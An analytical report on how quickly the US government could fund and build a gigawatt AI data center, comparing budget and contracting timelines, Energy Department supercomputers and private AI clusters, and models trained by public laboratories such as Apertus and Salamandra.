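The Pentagon's budget process is the best documented. An armed service or defense agency writes a project into its plan, and the defense secretary's staff weigh it against the department's other priorities. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then settles the president's budget request, which normally goes to Congress in February for a fiscal year that begins on October 1.

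Hale and Lord (2024), in *Written Statement*, told senators that building and passing a defense budget "can take at least two years." They led the Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE) Reform, which Congress created to study how the Pentagon plans and spends its money. According to the commission, the Pentagon could start something new in fiscal 2025 only if it had the idea in 2023 or earlier. To budget for a data center on this schedule, planners would have to estimate the price of chips that may not exist yet.

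After Congress appropriates the money, OMB apportions it, releasing it to the agency in installments. The law gives OMB up to 30 days to apportion the money. The agency can then ask companies for bids.

GAO's *Defense Contracts* (2024) measures how long the Pentagon takes from that request to a signed contract. For awards of $50 million or more, the median rose from 185 days in fiscal 2019 to 255 in 2022, while smaller awards got faster. Over the four years, the median for a new stand-alone contract worth at least $250 million was 322 days. These figures leave out the months officials spend deciding what to ask for. A losing bidder can also protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to stop work until then.

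### When Congress is late

All this assumes Congress finishes its annual spending bills on time, which it almost never does. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Continuing Resolutions* (2025), Congress passed at least one continuing resolution, or stopgap, in all but three of the 49 fiscal years from 1977 to 2025. Since fiscal 1998, stopgaps have covered an average of 118 days a year before Congress finished the spending bills.

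An existing program can usually continue under a stopgap at about last year's budget. A new one generally can't start, because the standard wording forbids agencies to "initiate or resume any project or activity" that wasn't funded the year before. Before fiscal 2018, the Pentagon expected this rule to delay about 75 weapons programs. A member of the budget commission told Federal News Network that the Pentagon was holding up new programs for four to six months at a time. In fiscal 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2025, stopgaps covered most of the government for the whole year.

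Agencies can sometimes start new work with money left over from earlier years. Congress can also write an exception, called an anomaly, into the stopgap. In late November 2026 OMB requested a list of anomalies for a stopgap lasting until March 31, including $2 billion more for NASA's Artemis moon program and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, according to *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) by the law firm Akin. An AI project backed by the president could get onto such a list, though Akin notes that Golden Dome itself has met some resistance.

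If Congress can't agree even on a stopgap, agencies without money have to shut down. Agencies shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, and parts of the government shut down twice in early 2026, for 4 and 76 days, according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. A contractor that already has its money can often keep building through a shutdown, but the officials negotiating a new contract may have to stop work.

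The next government shutdown deadline is December 11, 2026. By the end of November, none of the 12 annual spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, said he wasn't hearing anyone talk about finishing them, only about another stopgap until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

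### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is probably the closest recent precedent for a large public project in computing hardware. It provided $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories in the United States, and the Commerce Department had to set up a new office to award the money.

| Date | Event | Months after the Act became law |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2021 | Congress authorizes chip subsidies but provides no money | 19 months before |
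| August 9, 2022 | President Biden signs the CHIPS Act | 0 |
| February 28, 2023 | The Commerce Department invites the first applications | 7 |
| December 11, 2023 | First preliminary award: BAE Systems, $35 million | 16 |
| April 8, 2024 | Preliminary award to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, $6.6 billion | 20 |
| September 24, 2024 | First final award: Polar Semiconductor, $123 million | 25 |
| November 15, 2024 | Final award to TSMC | 27 |
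| Fourth quarter of 2024 | TSMC's first Arizona factory begins volume production | 26 to 29 |

The last row makes the program look faster than it was. TSMC began building the factory in April 2021, before Congress had provided any money and more than three years before the final award. The company expected a subsidy and could afford to wait for it. A state project with no money of its own couldn't have started until the funds arrived.

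Chip factories are harder to build than data centers, so their construction times don't apply to data centers. The 25 months before the first final award are more relevant, because a new AI agency would also have to hire staff, write rules and negotiate with large companies. Concern about the law's environmental reviews led Congress to exempt many of the projects from them in October 2024, more than two years after it approved the money.

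### AI data centers on federal land

The Energy Department wants companies to build AI data centers on its land, an approach that needs very little public money. It owns large tracts from the nuclear weapons program, some of which already have power lines and water supplies. In April 2025 it asked for information about 16 possible sites, aiming to have data centers running by the end of 2027. That July it picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

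Paducah is the furthest along of the four. The Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and announced its choice of companies in July 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus and NextEra Energy will build the power supply, at a private cost of more than $100 billion. State regulators still had to approve the electricity agreement, and Brookfield was talking to possible tenants, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026). The department expects construction to finish in 2031, but a statement from the partners, quoted in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, gives 2032.

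At Savannah River, the department asked for proposals in September 2025 and chose the contractor Amentum in July 2026. The selection only allowed Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt site, with permits and security reviews still to come (MeriTalk, *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*). In August the department turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge, at least for now, to concentrate on finalizing leases elsewhere (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). It doesn't appear to have announced a developer for Idaho.

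The biggest project is at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio, where a group led by the Japanese company SoftBank plans a 10-gigawatt data center. When the utility AEP announced its part in March 2026, it was only beginning to plan a route for the transmission line.

The department took eight months to choose a developer at Paducah and ten at Savannah River. That is close to GAO's median for large defense contracts, although the department was offering land rather than buying anything. Nearly 16 months passed between the first request for information and the Paducah announcement. The size of the world's largest AI data center would have roughly tripled in that time if it followed the ten-month doubling trend in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

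These sites also won't give the government any computing power of its own. It will be the landlord, and if it wants to use the chips it will have to rent them like any other customer.

### How quickly companies build

The best-known fast build is Colossus, the data center in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI set up in 2024. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, write that the company erected it "from scratch in 122 days", but xAI started with an empty factory and so did not have to put up a building. The 122 days also cover only the first 100,000 or so chips. The site's later capacity of about 300 megawatts includes chips that xAI added afterwards.

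xAI bought a warehouse for a second site, Colossus 2, in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later. Other companies took around 15 months to build large clusters, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

A full gigawatt usually takes longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, and the shortest time is xAI's projection for Colossus 2. Epoch's September 2026 ranking listed the site at about 946 megawatts, 18 months after xAI bought the warehouse. That figure probably excludes cooling, so the whole site may have passed a gigawatt, but the projection was at least slightly optimistic.

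Epoch AI starts counting when satellite images or permits show that work has begun on the land, so these times exclude a company's search for a site, application for a grid connection and negotiations with lenders. Financing can be fairly quick. Anthropic found lenders for nearly all of its $50 billion building program within about nine months.

Getting power can take much longer than raising money, because some sites wait years for a grid connection. xAI used its own gas turbines and, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*, got around permitting rules by acquiring power infrastructure across the state line in Mississippi. This led to complaints about pollution and trouble with regulators. Other companies look for places where power is easier to get. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* finds that many of the largest American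 sites are going to the Midwest and South, where there is more natural gas and less red tape.

A government project would need the same turbines and transformers. Local opposition is also growing. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, though these don't apply in the city.

### The government's shortcuts

In an emergency, Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation, which provides money outside the annual budget. The White House asked for emergency Covid money on February 24, 2020, and had it by March 6. A supplemental avoids the two-year budget process, and it avoids the ban on new programs because it is new money for a stated purpose. But Congress has to agree that there is an emergency. After a technical failure grounded flights nationwide in November 2026, the transportation secretary asked for $50.1 billion to overhaul air traffic control,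 and both parties were skeptical, according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). One gigawatt of data center would cost more than that, about $56 billion at Paducah's prices.

Agencies can also skip competitive bidding when a need is urgent. Judging by GAO's figures, this may save less time than expected. In fiscal 2022, the median stand-alone defense contract of $50 million or more took 262 days with competition and 207 without. The year before, the median was longer without competition. Many of the contracts awarded without competition weren't urgent, so officials in a hurry could presumably move faster, but they would still have to negotiate price and terms with a company that knew it had no rival.

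Having a contract already in place helps more. When the Pentagon placed an order of $250 million or more under an existing contract, the median time was 129 days, against 322 for a new contract. The orders may have been simpler purchases, which would explain part of the difference. Still, a government that might need a data center quickly could negotiate general terms with several builders in advance.

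Other transaction agreements, which Operation Warp Speed used for most of its vaccine money, would save time on paperwork, but the agency would still have to get an appropriation and negotiate. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act could shorten the wait for transformers or turbines, but not for permits.

Building on federal land removes the need to buy a site and may avoid some local zoning rules, but other constraints remain. At Paducah, the state still has to approve the power agreement, and construction will have to fit around the cleanup of the old uranium plant, which the Department of Energy doesn't expect to finish until 2065.

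The Trump administration has also tried to speed up ordinary purchasing. In April 2025 the president ordered officials to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, down to what the law requires, and the annual defense law passed that December made further changes at the Pentagon. GAO's figures end in 2022, so awards may be quicker now. These reforms can shorten the time from solicitation to contract, but they don't affect how long Congress takes. Hale and Lord's commission had wanted to let the Pentagon start new programs during a stopgap once the relevant committees had approved them. A bill to speed up permits was still unfinished in early December 2026.

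### Two timelines for one gigawatt

Suppose the president decides on January 4, 2027, to build a one-gigawatt data center for a government AI project.

On the ordinary route, the decision comes too late for the fiscal 2028 request, so the project goes into the 2029 request. Congress is 118 days late, which is the average, OMB takes its full 30 days, and the contract takes GAO's median of 322 days. A losing bidder then holds up the work for 100 days. The environmental review runs alongside these steps and finishes before construction begins.

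On the emergency route, Congress passes a supplemental in 30 days, nearly three times as long as it took in 2020. OMB releases the money in a week. Officials then spend 60 days negotiating with a company that already has a suitable site, permits and a power supply, and no protest delays the work. The 60 days are a guess, since GAO doesn't measure this kind of agreement. Both routes use Epoch's range for construction time.

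| Step | Ordinary route | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|
| President decides to build | January 4, 2027 | January 4, 2027 |
| Request reaches Congress | February 2028 | January 2027 |
| Money becomes law | January 27, 2029 | February 3, 2027 |
| OMB releases the money | February 26, 2029 | February 10, 2027 |
| Agency asks for bids | March 1, 2029 | No bidding |
| Agency signs the contract | January 17, 2030 | April 11, 2027 |
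| Construction starts | April 27, 2030 | April 11, 2027 |
| One gigawatt, fastest construction | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| One gigawatt, slowest construction | December 2033 | November 2030 |

The ordinary route takes between 4.3 and 6.9 years, and the emergency route takes between 1.3 and 3.9 years. The three-year difference comes entirely before construction. The ordinary route would be about a year shorter if the project had been included in the 2028 budget request. It would be at least eight months longer if Congress passed a full-year stopgap with no exception for the project.

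A company that spent nine months finding a site and raising money, then built at the same speed, would have its gigawatt between late 2028 and spring 2031. So the emergency route could match a private builder, assuming a company has already found the site and arranged the power, which is often the slow part. If the government had to do that itself, it could easily take several years longer.

These delays mostly affect a project built from nothing. A government that took over a lab would also take over its contracts for working data centers. In a partnership, the companies could start building before the public money arrived, as TSMC did.

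### Changes of Congress and president

On the ordinary timeline, the funding would become law a week after the presidential inauguration of January 20, 2029. One president would have requested it, a Congress elected in November 2028 would have to pass it, and another president would have to sign it. Two more congressional elections would take place before the slowest version of the site was finished.

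Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January, following the November 2026 midterms. Senator Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants a stopgap funding bill to last into the new year so that Democrats can shape the final 2027 spending bills. They will still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature for most bills (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The same obstacles would make it hard for Trump to fund a new AI project.

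Republicans could try to fund a government-run AI project before they lose their majorities. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass some spending with a simple majority, and Trump has urged senators to use it for another $350 billion in defense spending. But the outgoing Congress has only a few weeks left, and Republican appropriators are already uneasy about paying for defense this way.

Multiyear money is safer once it is law. A single law, the CHIPS Act, provided $39 billion for factories in installments over five fiscal years, and a later Congress would have had to pass another law to take the money back. Republicans won the House three months after Biden signed the Act, and in March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to scrap it, but the law survived.

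But it didn't protect every deal from a new president. In August 2025 the administration turned most of Intel's unpaid subsidy into part of a government shareholding in the company. Democrats also worry about "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to decide. Murray and Representative Rosa DeLauro, her counterpart in the House, consider this illegal, and Akin expects them to demand limits on it in the 2027 bills.

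A contractor building a government data center would therefore want as much of the money as possible committed to its contract at the start. About 70 percent of Paducah's cost is for equipment, much of which a builder would normally order late to get the newest chips. Paying for everything at the start would protect the project from the next election but might leave it with older hardware. If the government waited to buy the chips, Congress might no longer be willing to pay for them once the building was finished.

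## Government supercomputers compared with private AI clusters

The US government could start training AI models without waiting for a new data center. The Energy Department already owns three of the four fastest computers in the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, and has announced several more. But these machines have much less capacity for training AI than their rankings suggest.

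### Why the rankings mislead

The TOP500 rates computers by how quickly they solve a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Scientists need that precision to simulate a nuclear explosion or the climate, because small rounding errors can build up over many steps. AI training works with much less precise numbers, so labs use 16-bit or even 8-bit arithmetic. These calculations need less circuitry and memory, so a chip designed for them can do far more per second.

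The top rank on the November 2026 list is a poor guide to AI performance. China's LineShine reached 2.2 exaflops on the 64-bit test (an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second), ahead of 1.8 for El Capitan, the fastest American machine. But Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that LineShine has no accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI work. Using lower-precision numbers makes it only 3.6 times faster, a smaller gain than machines with accelerators get.

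Most of the largest private clusters aren't on the Top500 list, because submitting results is voluntary. Only 27 machines joined in November, the fewest since the list began in 1993. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organizers blame the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to get. Public laboratories are already competing with technology companies for hardware and seem to be losing.

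Announcements can overstate the computing power of government systems. Nvidia claimed 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox, two AI systems planned at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. That is about 800 times El Capitan's 64-bit peak, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* says the figure is almost certainly for very low-precision arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, a fairer comparison for AI training, the two systems would have about six times El Capitan's capacity.

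### El Capitan in H100-equivalents

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, according to LLNL's *Reference Systems*. To compare it with a private cluster, one needs its speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put it at 22 percent of Colossus, xAI's first data center in Memphis, which they rate at 2.0 × 10^20 operations per second. El Capitan's peak is therefore

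0.22 × 2.0 × 10^20 = 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second,

or about 9.9 × 10^14 per chip.

The speed of an H100 comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which rates xAI's second Memphis site at 2.20 × 10^21 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic and at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. One H100 therefore counts as about 1.98 × 10^15 operations in 8-bit and half that, 9.9 × 10^14, in 16-bit. Dividing one by the other gives

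4.4 × 10^19 ÷ 9.9 × 10^14 ≈ 44,000 H100-equivalents.

El Capitan drew just under 30 megawatts during the ranking test. Each of its chips has almost exactly the computing power of one H100, and the whole machine has about 4 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. If El Capitan ran at 40 percent of its peak for 100 days, it would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Colossus 2 could do that in four days at the same efficiency.

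These figures are theoretical peaks. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a lab that moved to El Capitan would probably need time to reach the same efficiency.

The conversion can also change how two machines compare in size. On the 64-bit test, Lux, a new system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, scores only a sixth as high as Frontier, which is at the same lab. But Lux's 16-bit capacity is about 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly two-thirds of Frontier's, with about a tenth as many chips.

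### The Energy Department's machines

The table lists the department's largest operating machines and the main ones it has announced. For the newer systems, the contract column gives the announcement date. The power figures for the first three machines come from the TOP500 test. Those for Equinox and Solstice are estimates based on Colossus 2, where 110,000 similar chips need about 239 megawatts.

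| Machine and laboratory | Owner or funder | Chips | Megawatts | Contract | Operating date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, Lawrence Livermore | Energy Department | 44,544 AMD MI300A | 30 | August 2019 | 2024 | In use for classified work |
| Frontier, Oak Ridge | Energy Department | About 38,000 AMD MI250X | 25 | May 2019 | 2022, general users 2023 | In use |
| Aurora, Argonne | Energy Department | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 39 | 2015, revised 2019 | January 2025 | In use |
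| Lux, Oak Ridge | Energy Department and AMD | About 4,030 AMD MI355X | About 6 for the chips alone | October 2025 | November 2026 | Open to users |
| Equinox, Argonne | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 22 | October 2025 | Planned for early 2026 | Probably late |
| Solstice, Argonne | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | About 220 | October 2025 | No firm date | Argonne is seeking investors |
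| Doudna, Lawrence Berkeley | Energy Department | Nvidia Vera Rubin | — | May 2025 | Planned for late 2026 | Not yet open in June |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | Partnership with AMD and HPE | AMD MI430X | — | October 2025 | 2029 | Due for delivery in 2028 |

Aurora had the worst delays. The department ordered it in 2015 as a machine of 0.18 exaflops, due in 2018. Intel then dropped the processor it depended on, and in 2017 the department changed the plan to a much larger machine, due in 2021. Manufacturing problems at Intel delayed the new chips too. Aurora passed one exaflop in May 2024 with 87 percent of the machine running, and opened to researchers in January 2025. That was more than three years behind the revised schedule, though the finished machine was about ten times as powerful as the one the department first ordered.

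Frontier took about four years from contract to general use, and El Capitan about five. One reason is that the department often orders such machines before their chips exist. Discovery will follow the same pattern, with delivery in 2028 and first users in 2029, according to Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL*.

For Lux, the department used chips that AMD was already selling. The system opened about 13 months after its announcement, which is fast for a government supercomputer but later than the original plan of early 2026. In July, StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* reported that Lux was under construction and that its first projects would start in October. Equinox was due in the first half of 2026, but in November TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) still described Lux as the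 first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live.

The department is also changing how it pays for these machines. It bought Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan with appropriated money, but AMD is paying part of the cost of Lux. In return, half the time on Lux is for paying users, and AMD will use some of it to test its own products. Lux and Discovery are part of the same deal, which TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers* puts at more than $1 billion.

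In July 2026, Argonne asked companies how they might help build a center with 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI accelerators). Smith (2026) reports in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that Nvidia had agreed to supply the GPUs and that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. The center matches Solstice in size and location, so it is presumably the same project or its replacement.

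According to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), the laboratory also wants to hear from organizations that might sponsor or reserve capacity. Private funding could get the machine built without waiting for Congress. But investors who put in $6 billion will want to use the chips or rent them out, and if the government later needed the whole machine, it might have to buy the investors out.

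The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, is also getting two systems at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026). Companies and other partners have promised the Genesis Mission $2.5 billion in computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). That amount is useful for research, but it is spread across 297 projects.

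### The largest private sites

In November 2026, the site Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest private one. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its power for computing equipment at 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2, which led in September. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two isn't certain.

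Colossus 2 is still ahead in computing power because its chips perform more computation per watt. The New Carlisle figure below is Epoch AI's June projection, and the Abilene figure follows from a combined total for Abilene and Colossus 2 in ITPro.

| Site | Operator and main users | Megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | About 820,000 |
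| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI, with Anthropic and Cursor | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | About 1,010,000 |
| Solstice (planned) | Argonne and partners | About 220 | About 250,000 |
| El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 30 | About 44,000 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge and AMD | — | About 10,000 |

Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Computing power has grown faster than electrical power, which doubles every ten months, because each generation of chips is more efficient. Frontier took four years to go from contract to general use, and at the current rate the record would grow more than a hundredfold in that time. The trend may well slow within four years, but even at half the speed the record would grow about tenfold.

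xAI has moved faster with Colossus 2 than the Energy Department has with Solstice and Equinox. The first Colossus 2 cluster had about 110,000 Nvidia chips, the same number as the two government systems combined. Epoch AI thinks the cluster was running by October 2025, eight months after land clearing began. The Energy Department announced its two systems that same month. By June 2026, xAI had quadrupled the site's computing power. Argonne issued its request for partners in July 2026.

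Solstice would have been among the largest AI data centers in the world in spring 2025. If the first phase of Argonne's center started in January 2027 and took the full 18 months, it would finish in mid-2028. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by then, about 15 times as many.

Much of the gap is due to spending. El Capitan's contract was worth about $600 million, while Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion, about 60 times as much for 25 times the computing power. The comparison is rough, because the contract didn't cover the building and the Colossus 2 estimate probably includes it, but it doesn't suggest that the department overpaid for its chips.

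### The shift from public to private ownership

Governments had the largest AI computers until recently. In 2019 the leader was Summit at Oak Ridge, but by March 2025 the privately owned Colossus had more than 50 times Summit's computing power. Pilz and colleagues traced this change with a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and 2025. It includes only systems with AI chips and at least 1 percent of the leading machine's performance when they opened.

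One dataset of AI supercomputers was compiled from web searches, company announcements, the TOP500 and lists of well-known AI models. Its performance figures are estimates based on the number and type of chips. Private companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and about 80 percent in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent, and the rest had mixed ownership or funding. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years.

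The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. A single missing system could noticeably change the shares. Governments usually publish more about their machines than companies do, so the missing systems are probably mostly private, and the real shift toward private ownership may have been larger.

Epoch AI appears to continue this work in its database of GPU clusters, last updated in March 2026. Its newer list of AI data centers, based partly on satellite images, covered an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing by September. Epoch does not seem to have produced a new estimate of the public share from either source. The TOP500's organizers say that five American technology companies owned about 71 percent of global AI computing power in late 2025.

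Private sites have also grown faster than Pilz and colleagues expected. On their trend, the leading system would have reached just under 7 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second by June 2026, but Colossus 2 was at about 1.1 × 10^21. Because the department opened nothing larger than El Capitan, its largest system fell from 22 percent of the leading site's computing power to 4 percent in under two years.

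### Europe, the United Kingdom and Japan

Other democracies have less public computing power. Europe's fastest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equivalent to one H100. Switzerland's Alps has nearly 11,000 of the same chips, and Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400. Japan's Fugaku is ninth in the TOP500 but has no GPUs, so ABCI 3.0, a public AI system with about 6,100 Nvidia H200s, is a better comparison. These four GPU machines together have about as much capacity as El Capitan.

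A larger German system called Blue Lion should open in 2027, according to NVIDIA (2026). The European Union is also funding a network of smaller "AI factories" for researchers and businesses. The system at HammerHAI, the AI factory in Stuttgart, costs €55 million ($65 million) according to HPE, while Colossus 2 cost more than 500 times as much.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are much more ambitious. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for four, with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and a €20 billion fund to attract private investors. That April it raised the number to as many as five. It received 76 expressions of interest within a few months, but the EU didn't change the law to allow the gigafactories until January 2026. Each gigafactory would have about as much computing power as Solstice if it used the same chips.

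No gigafactory seems to have been under construction by the middle of 2026. Epoch AI's June list, which includes planned sites once building has started, had only one EU site, a private campus for Microsoft in Sines, Portugal. The list isn't complete, so it could have missed an early project. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, public and private, and will have around 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, only about twice as much as New Carlisle.

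### How much of a machine one project could use

A training run couldn't normally have a whole government supercomputer to itself. According to Jon Peddie Research's *A beautiful machine*, El Capitan serves all three U.S. nuclear weapons laboratories, which use such machines to check that old warheads still work without detonating any. A president could order the laboratories to make room for AI training, but the weapons work would have to wait or move to older computers. On Frontier and Aurora, a yearly competition called INCITE awards up to 60 percent of the computing time to dozens of scientific projects.

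Lux offers about 3.5 million node-hours a year (a node is a group of eight GPUs). OLCF, the Oak Ridge computing center that runs it, reserves half of those hours for the Genesis Mission, enough to run the whole machine for about 145 days. Several projects share the Genesis half, including work on fusion plants and river forecasts. If a single project received all of it and used the chips at 40 percent of their peak, it could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, which Colossus 2 could do in less than a day and a half.

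Private companies also divide their machines among users. Colossus 2, for example, has three. Epoch AI counts some groups of buildings as single sites even if no network connects them. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the largest company systems consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

If that ratio still holds, the largest current run would need about 110,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan would be too small even if the weapons laboratories gave it up, but Solstice would be big enough if its investors and scientific users let one project take nearly half of it. Existing public machines are large enough for smaller models, and researchers have trained several on them. But Epoch AI projected in late 2025 that the largest training run could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years, ten times as many as Solstice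 would have.

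## AI models that governments have trained themselves

Public laboratories in several countries have trained language models from scratch, mostly on the supercomputers described above. These models are the closest thing to a test of a government project built from nothing, but an imperfect one, because most of the teams had little money and cared more about openness, local languages or science than about matching OpenAI.

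### Switzerland's Apertus

ETH Zurich and EPFL, two federal universities, started the Swiss AI Initiative in late 2023 and released its main model, Apertus, in September 2025. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors. The larger version of the model has 70 billion parameters (weights). The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using up to 4,096 GPUs, less than half of the Alps supercomputer.

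A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every parameter and token. For Apertus that gives

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

close to the team's own estimate of 6.74 × 10^24. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that is $12 million to $18 million, roughly what Anthropic spent every two hours in the third quarter of 2026. Salaries, failed runs and smaller experiments would come on top.

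Alps had never handled such a large job, and the early runs were unstable. A faulty GPU driver made performance unpredictable, a bug in the operating system crashed some machines, and the storage was too slow. The engineers fixed these problems with help from suppliers. At the speed they eventually reached, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days without interruptions, though they consider 90 days realistic.

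The table shows some of the scores, in percent, that Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured for the chat versions of Apertus and other models. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school math problems, HumanEval has short programming tasks, and INCLUDE has questions about regional knowledge in 44 languages. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a private nonprofit, and Salamandra comes from a public laboratory in Spain.

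| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 77.6 | 73.0 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 86.6 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 70.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 77.9 | 88.2 | 69.0 | 52.9 |
| Apertus 8B | 60.9 | 62.9 | 67.0 | 54.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 72.4 | 84.5 | 86.7 | 53.4 |
| Salamandra 7B | 52.4 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 42.1 |

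Like Apertus, Meta's Llama 3.3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it needed roughly as much compute. But it came out nine months earlier and scored 18 points higher on MMLU, a difference that a shortage of chips can't explain.

Some of the gap with rival models comes from the team's choices. They used only openly available data and left out websites whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away, even if the owners objected only after an earlier crawl had collected their pages. About 40 percent of the training data was in languages other than English. The team also hadn't yet used a late stage of training, common among the rivals, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. This stage helps with math and programming.

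But Apertus was already behind before tuning. The untuned 70B model scored 65 percent on MMLU, while the untuned Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 76 percent. Openness seems to be only part of the explanation. The Allen Institute also publishes its data and methods, and its OLMo 2 model beat Apertus on MMLU and GSM8K with about a fifth of the compute, though OLMo 2 concentrates on English.

Apertus did better at some of its makers' priorities. It translated Romansh, one of Switzerland's national languages, better than Llama 3.3 did. But it was still far from the frontier. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, it scored 31 percent, where guessing would score 25. OpenAI reported about 86 percent on a harder selection of the same questions for GPT-5, which it had released a month before Apertus appeared.

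### Spain's Salamandra and Argonne's AuroraGPT

The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained Salamandra as part of ALIA, Spain's public AI program. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 2, 7 and 40 billion parameters, trained on computer code and text in 35 European languages. According to *La Leaderboard* (2025), training the 7B model took 49 days on 512 chips, or about 602,000 GPU-hours, and used 12.9 trillion tokens. Its exact size is 7.8 billion parameters, so training it took about 6.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

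Meta's Llama 3.1 8B used only about 20 percent more training compute than the Spanish model, but scored 20 points higher on MMLU and 62 points higher on GSM8K. The Spanish team had not yet trained its chat models on human preferences, which probably explains some of the difference. As with Apertus, though, a public laboratory used about as much compute as a company and got a weaker model.

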